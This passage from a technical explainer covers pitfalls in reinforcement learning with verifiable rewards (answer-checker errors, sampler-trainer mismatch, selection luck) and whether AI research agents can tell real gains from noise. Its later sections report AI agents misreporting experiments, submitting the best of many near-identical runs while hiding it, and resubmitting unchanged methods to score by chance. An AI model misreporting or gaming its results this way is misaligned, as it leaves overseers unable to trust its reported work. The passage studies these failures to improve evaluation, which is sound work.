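The test also misses any bug that was also in the original run. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes one in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face. During one correction step, the code replaced each token's probability ratio with the average over the whole answer. Loss and reward curves looked normal, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification. Working through a two-token example by hand is a quick way to make that comparison. If the ratios should be 1.2 and 0.8 and the program returns about 1.0 for both, the code is wrong.

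### The answer checker must agree with a person

The fourth test compares the checker's verdicts with hand-labelled answers and counts rejected correct answers separately from accepted wrong ones. If the checker accepts all 100 correct answers in a sample, it probably rejects fewer than 3% of correct answers overall. The sample should include equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5, and unfinished answers in which a poorly written checker might mistake an intermediate number for the final answer.

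Small differences in the checker's error rates can produce an apparent gain. Suppose two models each solve 75% of the questions, but the checker rejects 10% of the first model's correct answers and only 6% of the second's because the second model formats its answers better. The measured scores are 67.5% and 70.5%, a three-point gain with no difference in ability.

Verma found that a scoring fault in a 200-question test made a trained Qwen3 model look broken. The model's written reasoning used up the 512-token limit before the final answer, and the program then picked up a number from the unfinished text. With longer answers allowed, reasoning mode switched off and strict extraction, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%, so the corrected test showed almost no effect of training.

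Hand labels made before training can also miss checker errors that the model later learns to trigger, so the tester needs to label a new sample after training. Even a perfect checker doesn't guarantee that the training program uses its results correctly.

### When sampling and training software disagree

None of these tests reliably catches a mismatch between the inference and training software. To save time, most pipelines sample rollouts with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and calculate updates with separate training software such as FSDP. Both load the same parameters but do the arithmetic in a different order, so rounding differences lead them to compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

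GRPO assumes that the rollouts come from the model it is updating. If the sampler picks a token more often than the trainer's probabilities imply, that token has too much influence on the update. Suppose the next token can only be A or B, and A leads to slightly better answers. Both have positive advantages because the text so far is promising. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.90 and the sampler gives it 0.85. The update raises A's score relative to B's by (1 − 0.90) times the advantage each time the sampler picks A, and lowers it by 0.90 times the advantage each time the sampler picks B.

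| Token | Advantage | Push on A's score | Average contribution at the trainer's probabilities | Average contribution at the sampler's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.12 | +0.012 | 0.90 × 0.012 = +0.0108 | 0.85 × 0.012 = +0.0102 |
| B | +0.10 | −0.090 | 0.10 × −0.090 = −0.0090 | 0.15 × −0.090 = −0.0135 |
| Total | | | +0.0018 | −0.0033 |

The update should make A more likely, but on average it makes A less likely. More rollouts would not fix this, because the average itself is wrong.

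Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the part of this error that depends only on the average advantage and call it drift. If both tokens had an advantage of +0.10, the correct average update would be zero, but the mismatched average update would be −0.005. Positive advantages move the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's, and negative ones move them away. GRPO makes advantages average to zero over a question, but not at each point in an answer. Drift remains because advantages tend to be positive on the way to a correct result and negative after a mistake.

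This is also why the constant-reward test does not detect the fault, since subtracting the group's average removes the reward before the mismatch can affect it. Setting every advantage to +1 instead would reveal the drift, but only when averaged over many noisy rollouts. It is easier to have both programs score the same tokens and compare the results. LMSYS's *Power Up FSDP2 as a Flexible Training Backend for Miles* (2025) describes how the Miles training framework logs this difference throughout training.

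### Evidence that the mismatch matters

Yao, Liu and colleagues drew attention to the problem in August 2025 with the online article *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. In tests that included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they found tokens that vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave a probability of 0.

A month later, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced much of the variation in sampled text to the effect of batch size on rounding. The company asked a large Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 responses were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds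 instead of 26.

Thinking Machines then made the sampler and trainer compute identical probabilities. Reinforcement learning ran smoothly with this change or with a mathematical correction for the mismatch. With neither, the reward collapsed partway through training. The article shows one run of each kind, but later work found the same pattern.

The best-controlled comparison is in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which introduced VeXact, a sampler that matches the trainer bit for bit. The paper reports training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with vLLM and with VeXact, keeping everything else the same. The AIME 2024 score peaked at about 0.29 with vLLM before falling to 0.07, and reached 0.53 with VeXact.

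The same experiments show why the usual charts can hide the fault. In many pipelines, the trainer recalculates the probabilities of the sampled tokens and uses those in the GRPO ratio. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, as it should, even if the sampler used different probabilities. In one GRPO run with a smaller model, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, while the charts of how far the model had moved stayed almost flat. The falling reward revealed a problem but didn't identify the cause. A milder mismatch might only lower the final score, without making any chart look unusual.

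### Correcting the update or removing the mismatch

Yao and colleagues corrected the update by multiplying each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, a technique called importance sampling. In the example, the weights are 0.90/0.85 for A and 0.10/0.15 for B, which restores the correct average of +0.0018. But a token with a probability of 0.5 in the trainer and 0.001 in the sampler would get a weight of 500 and could dominate a batch. They therefore capped the weight, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. Several training frameworks, including verl and OpenRLHF, adopted this correction.

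Large weights are most common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated that exact weights on one such model raised the upper bound on random error in the gradient more than twentyfold. They propose a cap that tightens as the trainer's confidence in a token grows. It gave all three models the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

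Qi and colleagues instead reduced the mismatch at its source by replacing BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 stores 10 binary digits of the fraction, compared with 7 in BF16, but covers a much smaller range of sizes, so the software has to rescale very small gradients. The switch made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

On the set of 1,460 solvable problems, ordinary GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% accuracy in the verl framework and 84% in the Oat framework, then collapsed. With a capped correction for each token, it peaked at 82% and 88% but still collapsed. With a correction based on whole answers, training stayed stable and reached 95%, while training in FP16 reached 99%. Collapse can come early enough to affect published experiments, many of which run for several hundred steps. A 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama became unstable after about 150 steps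 in BF16.

In FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. A comparison of two algorithms in BF16 may therefore be measuring which one is less affected by the mismatch. Running more seeds would confirm that one algorithm is ahead but wouldn't show why.

The best correction also depends on where the mismatch comes from. Li and colleagues compared a sampler that stored numbers in 8 bits with one that kept using the starting model's parameters while the trainer updated its own. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps, three times per configuration. Score centering, one of the corrections they tested, removes the drift by subtracting the sampler's average push at each position. In the example with tokens A and B, it gives +0.0026, which has the right sign but not quite the right size.

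| Correction | Accuracy with the 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with the outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| No mismatch | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The model started at 8.2%, so training with an outdated sampler and no correction destroyed what ability it had. Differences of two or three points in the table could be due to chance, because the test had only 64 problems with eight answers each. The larger gaps show that a correction suited to rounding errors can work badly when the sampler's parameters are out of date. No correction in the table fully compensated for the outdated parameters.

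### Failures from one practitioner's record

Verma's book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, records one practitioner's training runs on one or a few GPUs. It cannot show how common a failure is, but it includes details that research papers usually leave out.

In one failed run, a model was trained to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward gave points for a correct answer and separate points for good habits, such as using the retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches, so the model could earn points for habits even when its answer was wrong. By step 1,000 the training reward was about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at about step 1,300. Verma suspected that answers were exceeding the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

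The fix was to multiply the points for good habits by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises with correctness. The program could have passed all four known-outcome tests despite this fault, because it correctly calculated a badly designed reward. Catching the fault required a separate measure of accuracy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same problem in a table of common bugs and recommends logging each part of the reward alongside the real task score.

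Another failure came from using about 36 questions per dataset to choose between checkpoints. The best-scoring checkpoint got 66.7% on one set of trivia questions and 41.7% on a set of search queries. With 500 questions per dataset, its scores were 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighbouring checkpoints swapped ranks. The 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4 with 500. The checkpoint's scores were also likely to fall on retesting because it was chosen for having the highest of several noisy scores.

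Two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two procedures must have differed in some way. Verma lists possible causes, including the answer checker and the search index, but does not resolve the conflict.

### A protocol for a claimed three-point gain

Suppose a paper reports that a new variant of GRPO scores 73% on MATH-500 and ordinary GRPO scores 70%, with one training run of each. By Wang's rule of thumb, evaluation noise alone gives the difference a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. The tests below start with those that need the least computing.

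| Step | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read every answer that the checker rejected, about 285 for the two models, and a sample of those it accepted | The lead disappears after correcting the checker's errors |
| 2 | Test both models again with 16 answers per question, a suitable prompt for each and enough tokens to finish | Ordinary GRPO catches up |
| 3 | Run the known-outcome tests on both training programs, and compare token probabilities between sampler and trainer | Ordinary GRPO catches up after repairs to its code or a switch to FP16 |
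| 4 | Train both methods five times with correct rewards | The 95% interval for the lead excludes three points |
| 5 | Train both methods with coin-flip rewards | The new variant leads by just as much |
| 6 | Test the trained models on new questions of similar difficulty | The lead disappears |

Before step 4, the tester should write down which checkpoint and benchmark will be used to compare the methods, and give both methods the same amount of tuning. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.2 points, as it was for GRPO on AIME 2024 in one earlier study, the seed-count formula gives three runs per method. Using five runs allows for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. With five runs per method, a t-test gives a margin of about 1.75 points either side of the measured lead.

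| Average lead over five runs each | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −1.25 to 2.25 | Drop the three-point claim |
| 1.5 points | −0.25 to 3.25 | Undecided, so train more models |
| 3.0 points | 1.25 to 4.75 | Continue to step 5 |

The ten runs in step 4 would take 1,920 processor-hours if each used as much compute as a run in *Spurious Rewards*. Step 5 would at least double that, because results with random rewards often vary more, so it makes sense only if the lead remains after step 4.

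The coin-flip runs test whether the new variant leads because it learns more from correct feedback. If it also beats ordinary GRPO by three points with random rewards, its higher score is real, but the paper should drop that explanation. If the lead appears only with correct rewards, the explanation becomes more credible.

Step 6 is the hardest to carry out in full. Miller estimates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions, far more than a year's competitions provide. A team with only 100 new questions can still look for a large drop, but it should limit its claim to the benchmark where it measured the gain.

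## Can AI agents tell a real gain from noise?

AI agents now propose changes to a training program, run an experiment on each one and report the best. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments in a few days can find improvements that a person would miss, but it also produces many more lucky results to choose from. The protocol for checking a claimed gain should therefore also include the number of attempts made before the claim.

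### The best of many runs

Suppose an agent trains J variants of a recipe and none of the changes has any effect. If the scores vary around a mean μ with a standard deviation of σ, the expected score of the best variant is

E[best] = μ + σ c_J

where c_J is the expected maximum of J independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 20 variants, c_J is about 1.87. If runs vary by 2 points, the best variant will beat the mean by 3.7 points on average.

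| Variants tried | c_J | Expected lead with one run each | Expected lead with three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 230 | 2.79 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

The usual significance threshold is too low when the winner is chosen from many variants. A single planned variant needs a lead of 3.3 points over a known mean to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, but the best of 20 variants needs a lead of 5.6 points.

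Luck still inflates the best score when some variants are truly better than others. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of 2, the best of 20 variants will score about 4.2 points above the mean. Only a fifth of that lead is real, because true differences make up 1/(1 + 4) of the total variance.

The remedy is to retrain the winner with new seeds and report only the new scores, since the luck that helped it win does not carry over. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) reports such a test for two agent-designed configurations of networks that solve a physics equation, each retrained ten times. One had reached an error of 0.00066 during the search, lower than in any of its ten retrainings. The other's original error of 0.0014 was close to its average on retraining. Both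 still reduced the error more than a hundredfold compared with the baseline, so the improvements were large, although the search score overstated one of them.

Running several seeds per variant makes it less likely that an agent will mistake noise for a gain, but doesn't rule it out. *WATERFALL* (2026), an automated search for reward functions, trains five or ten seeds for each candidate and shows the run closest to the median to its judge, a model that assesses recorded behaviour. This prevents a single lucky seed from representing a candidate, but a search that picks the best of many candidates still favours those whose median run was lucky.

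### A search through reinforcement learning programs

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms for simulated robots, driving and simple control problems. Each search tested about 230 programs in three rounds. All trained for 50,000 steps with one seed, about 18 trained for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the best five trained for a million steps with three seeds. The search then selected the highest-scoring of those five. This took about 87 processor-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for training every program in full.

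The selected programs beat their starting programs on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For nine of these, Li, Ge and colleagues trained the selected program again and compared the new score with the one that got it selected. The new score was lower in seven of the nine cases, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best expected performance. If drops and rises were equally likely, seven or more drops would occur about 9% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with the theory. The drops are small partly because the final choice was between only five programs, each with three runs. The paper also lists the same three seed numbers for all full-length training, so the retest may not have been fully independent. The researchers report the retested scores as their results.

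The choice of baseline affected the measured gains more than this selection effect did. On nine robot tasks, the search started once from the researchers' own implementation and once from stronger open-source code. The median gain was 20.1% from their own code and 2.6% from the stronger code. Six of the nine gains from the stronger code were smaller than the combined spread between seeds, and only one was significant at the 5% level in a t-test on the published averages and spreads. But all nine were positive, which would happen by chance about once in 512 cases, so the search probably found some real improvement, even if it was small on most tasks.

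Averages can also hide how often a program works. On a task in which a robot arm moves an object, the paper reports a 141-fold improvement in the average score. The selected program's three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, while the starting program averaged 6.8. The paper describes results like this as a solution that "sometimes trains".

### What agents report about their own experiments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, asked three agents to choose a research idea, run experiments and write a paper. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, producing 117 papers in total. The researchers then compared every paper with its code and logs.

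| Agent and model | Paper contradicts the code or results | Experiments too limited | Planned work missing or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 82% | 33% |

An experiment counted as too limited if, for example, it used one small dataset, one model size or one random seed where the claim needed several. The study doesn't give a separate rate for single seeds. Codex's papers rarely contradicted the files but often described experiments too small to support a firm conclusion, so honest reporting is not enough. Giving Codex faster processors did not consistently improve its papers, which suggests that the main problem was experimental design.

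An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts missed many of these errors. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with an average of 5.42, weighted by the acceptance rate, for human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewing agents that could also inspect the files scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower. The human papers did not go through the same inspection, so the study can't show whether people make these errors less often.

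Readers usually lack the records needed for such a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 24 research systems, 83% released code but only 38% released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Without a record of every run, a reader can't tell whether a reported score came from one attempt or was the best of fifty.

Newer agents still make errors of this kind, though some make far fewer. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135 papers by nine agents on 15 open problems in the computational and physical sciences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had judged each paper four times, and only 21 papers passed the judge's integrity check. OpenAI's astra-6 agent passed on 11 of the 15 problems, while six of the nine agents passed on none. The pass rate depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, a second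 judge using Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, compared with 6 for the first.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to learn what kind of errors these were. Of these numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors and 158 matched the right result. The other 53 lacked support, though 47 of them appeared in the agent's files for a different run, metric or experiment. In one case an agent reported a single seed's result as the average of three, and in another it reported the baseline's score as the new method's. Such mistakes can make one method look better than another that performed equally well.

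Simply searching the files for the reported number doesn't catch this. In the hand-checked samples, such a search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because they appeared somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the results file. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. It also failed to certify many correct numbers, so a person should check an uncertified number before concluding that the agent made it up.

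In Epoch AI's InnovationEval (October 2026), agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed they were aware of doing this. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow.

Agents can also catch a false gain. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that was choosing training data to improve a model's instruction following. The untrained model scored 47.3%. One trained version seemed to reach 52% on a 50-sample test with a standard error of 7 points. The agent switched to the full test of 541 prompts, which cut the standard error to 2.1 points, and correctly concluded that its training recipe was not helping.

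Human researchers make the same kinds of mistake. Earlier examples include a paper that compared the best of about a hundred checkpoints with a single baseline test, and another that took its main results from the most favourable of three seeds. In psychology, Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, a program that recomputed about 250,000 published p-values found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. None of these studies gives people and agents the same task and audit, so they don't show which group is more careful. Trying 20 useless variants creates the same 3.7-point bias whether a person or an agent does it.

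An agent's instructions can also affect what it finds. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none, both using only defensible methods. Both succeeded, by making different choices about the sample and the analysis. This single demonstration doesn't show how often agents tailor their analysis to a desired result unprompted, but an agent told to "improve the score" has a similar incentive. Fa and Culjak recommend that agents first try to disprove a claim, since extra checks now take little effort.

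### Whether the idea or the code produced the gain

An agent usually tests an idea by writing one program, and two programs for the same idea can score differently. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Their tasks were table-based classification problems, not reinforcement learning, which made thousands of tests affordable. Across three rounds of experiments, they collected 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks, using DeepSeek models. The main comparison covered 18 tasks and worked as follows:

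1. The researchers fixed written descriptions of four ideas, such as a rule for stopping training early.
2. For each idea, agents independently wrote five programs for selection and twelve more for reference.
3. A development set determined the best idea and its best program.
4. On separate test data, the researchers compared the selected program with the twelve new implementations of the same idea.

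The experiment used two agents, one limited to four model calls and one that could read and edit files over a longer session. Accuracy varied between programs for the same idea, with a standard deviation of about one point. Retraining the same program with different seeds would rarely have revealed this variation, because 69 to 83% of the programs that finished each scored exactly the same with all three seeds.

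| | Limited agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the selected program over the baseline | 0.48 points | 0.80 |
| Average gain of new programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.08 to 0.82 | 0.05 to 1.12 |

For the limited agent, about four fifths of the selected program's gain did not carry over to new implementations of the same idea. The difference was very uneven, with a median of only about 0.03 points for the limited agent and 0.02 for the freer one. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that faithfully followed the idea, removing one task reduced the freer agent's average difference from 0.33 points to 0.01.

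The ranking of ideas was more stable than these differences might suggest. The study's four main tests found no effect on the quality of choices from judging an idea by several programs instead of one, or by their average score instead of their best. On 7 of the 18 tasks for the limited agent and 10 for the freer one, every selection rule chose an idea with the best reference score. The study therefore supports keeping a good program, but gives little evidence that agents often choose the wrong idea because a better one was badly coded by chance.

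The same analysis gives a rule for spending a fixed number of runs. If J programs each run with K seeds, the variance of an idea's estimated quality is

σ²(programs)/J + σ²(seeds)/(JK)

Suppose the standard deviation is one point between programs and one point between seeds of the same program, and a team can afford twelve training runs. One program with twelve seeds gives a standard error of 1.04 points, three programs with four seeds each give 0.65, and twelve programs with one seed each give 0.41. When training costs much more than writing code, as it does in RLVR, the last option is the best way to assess an idea. Separate implementations can also expose bugs like the one in DeepSpeed, which would affect every seed of the same program. To assess one particular program, however, the team should run that program with several seeds.

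### Comparing an agent with others that lack its measurements

A score can be real without showing that the agent learned anything from its experiments. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Discovery Certification Protocol, which tests for such learning in up to three stages. The researchers fix the rules and thresholds before the agent starts.

The first stage tests the agent's final product on hidden data. The lower confidence limit of its gain must exceed a minimum set in advance.

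In the second stage, new agents try to match that score. They get the same model, budget, starting information and web pages, but not the first agent's history or any new measurements. They can use any valid method. If one of them comes within a small tolerance of the score, the claim fails. If none of n attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is

1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the permitted error rate. With 96 attempts and α at 0.01, the limit is 4.68%, just under the required 5%.

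The optional third stage starts pairs of agents from the same saved point. One agent in each pair receives true measurements and the other receives neutral messages. If true measurements help, the agents that receive them should do better. This resembles comparing correct rewards with random ones, except that the feedback goes to the research agent rather than to a model in training.

Ning and colleagues applied the protocol to two tasks built from real data, one on yacht design and one on radar signals. The first agent started with two results from a table of 16, measured eight more, and then had to complete the table. None of 96 new agents matched its score on either task, so both claims passed the second stage. This is not very surprising, because the new agents had only the two supplied results and the score depended on the whole table.

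The third stage was inconclusive for both tasks, because the yacht task's record was incomplete and the radar task's result was statistically uncertain. New agents with access to true measurements reached the original score in only 9 of 30 attempts on the yacht task and 16 of 30 on the radar task. The original result was valid, but another run of the same agent would often have scored lower. Two artificial tasks, on database tuning and a simulated chemical process, passed all three stages. In a packing puzzle, a new agent found two solutions that matched the score without new measurements, so that claim failed.

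The second stage could also expose some misleading RLVR gains. Suppose an agent reports that its new reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 70.8% on MATH-500, the same score that coin-flip rewards produced. If the rules allowed prompt changes and a two-point tolerance, another agent could match this score without training, because a paragraph of placeholder text in the prompt had already raised the untrained model to 68.8%.

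### How researchers checked a successful search

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the strongest success among these studies. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method used about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

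For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

(score after training − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero, which made it harder to win by exploiting a single test.

The researchers then checked the gains in several ways:

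- **New benchmark:** they tested the top method on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. It beat the untrained model for all ten problems.
- **Simulated conversations:** an auditing program called Petri tried to provoke the unwanted behaviour over one, three and five turns. The trained models did better in almost every comparison, and the researchers had not used these results to choose a method.
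- **Larger models:** they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.
- **General ability:** they rejected methods that clearly lowered scores on knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.
- **Code review:** a second AI model checked that the code matched its description and did not use benchmark data.

Chance is a poor explanation for these results. If the methods had no effect, the probability that all ten would beat the untrained model on the new benchmark would be about 1 in 1,024. The larger models also required new training runs, so a single lucky run can't explain those gains. The checks show that the models' behaviour changed, but not which part of each method changed it. Testing that would require placebo training data, like the random vocabulary that helped Qwen3-4B complete household tasks.

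The comparison with human researchers is less secure. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which the study had human proposals. But the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods, whereas 28 people supplied 30 ideas, about four per problem, and could not revise them. Suppose all the methods were equally good and single runs had a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per agent method and three per human idea, the agents' best would score about 5.3 points above the mean and the best human idea about 1.2, so selection alone would give the agents a lead of about 4 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

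They also looked for cheating in 1,601 agent sessions and excluded the 2.4% in which they found it. Some of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

### Whether benchmarks would detect a false gain

Some benchmarks ask agents to build parts of a training pipeline. *InnovatorBench* has 20 research tasks, including designing loss functions and rewards, and requires code that runs. The models it tested, from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4, struggled with fragile algorithms and managed their computing time poorly. The benchmark assesses correctness, performance, output quality and uncertainty. A performance score from one submission can show that the submission works, but not whether the same method would succeed again.

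Scores for the agents themselves are noisy too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that a few attempts are usually enough to get one good product, but ranking agents or their settings takes tens of runs. A benchmark that gives each agent one attempt can therefore easily rank two agents in the wrong order.

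A spurious reward would be harder to detect than noise. Suppose an agent trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward function that returns random values because of a bug. The MATH-500 score might still rise by 20 points, and it could rise in every repeated run. The agent would get full credit on a benchmark that scores only the final model. To catch the bug, evaluators would have to inspect the reward function, compare its results with those of a random reward, or repeat the training on a model that random rewards do not help.

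Stricter rules for the final test would remove much of the luck. For a search for better optimizers, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) requires evaluators to freeze the chosen program and train it from scratch on hidden tasks. They must also count failed runs and compare the program with a standard optimizer whose settings and budget they fixed before the search. These rules would not expose a spurious reward that reliably raises the score.

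A more direct test would include tasks with no real gain to find. Evaluators could give an agent, or a human researcher, two training programs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, ask which is better, and count the false claims of a gain. If an agent made no false claims in 20 such tasks, its true rate of false claims could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 60 tasks, the limit would be 4.9%. The test would also need tasks with real improvements of known size, because otherwise an agent that never claims a gain would get a perfect score.
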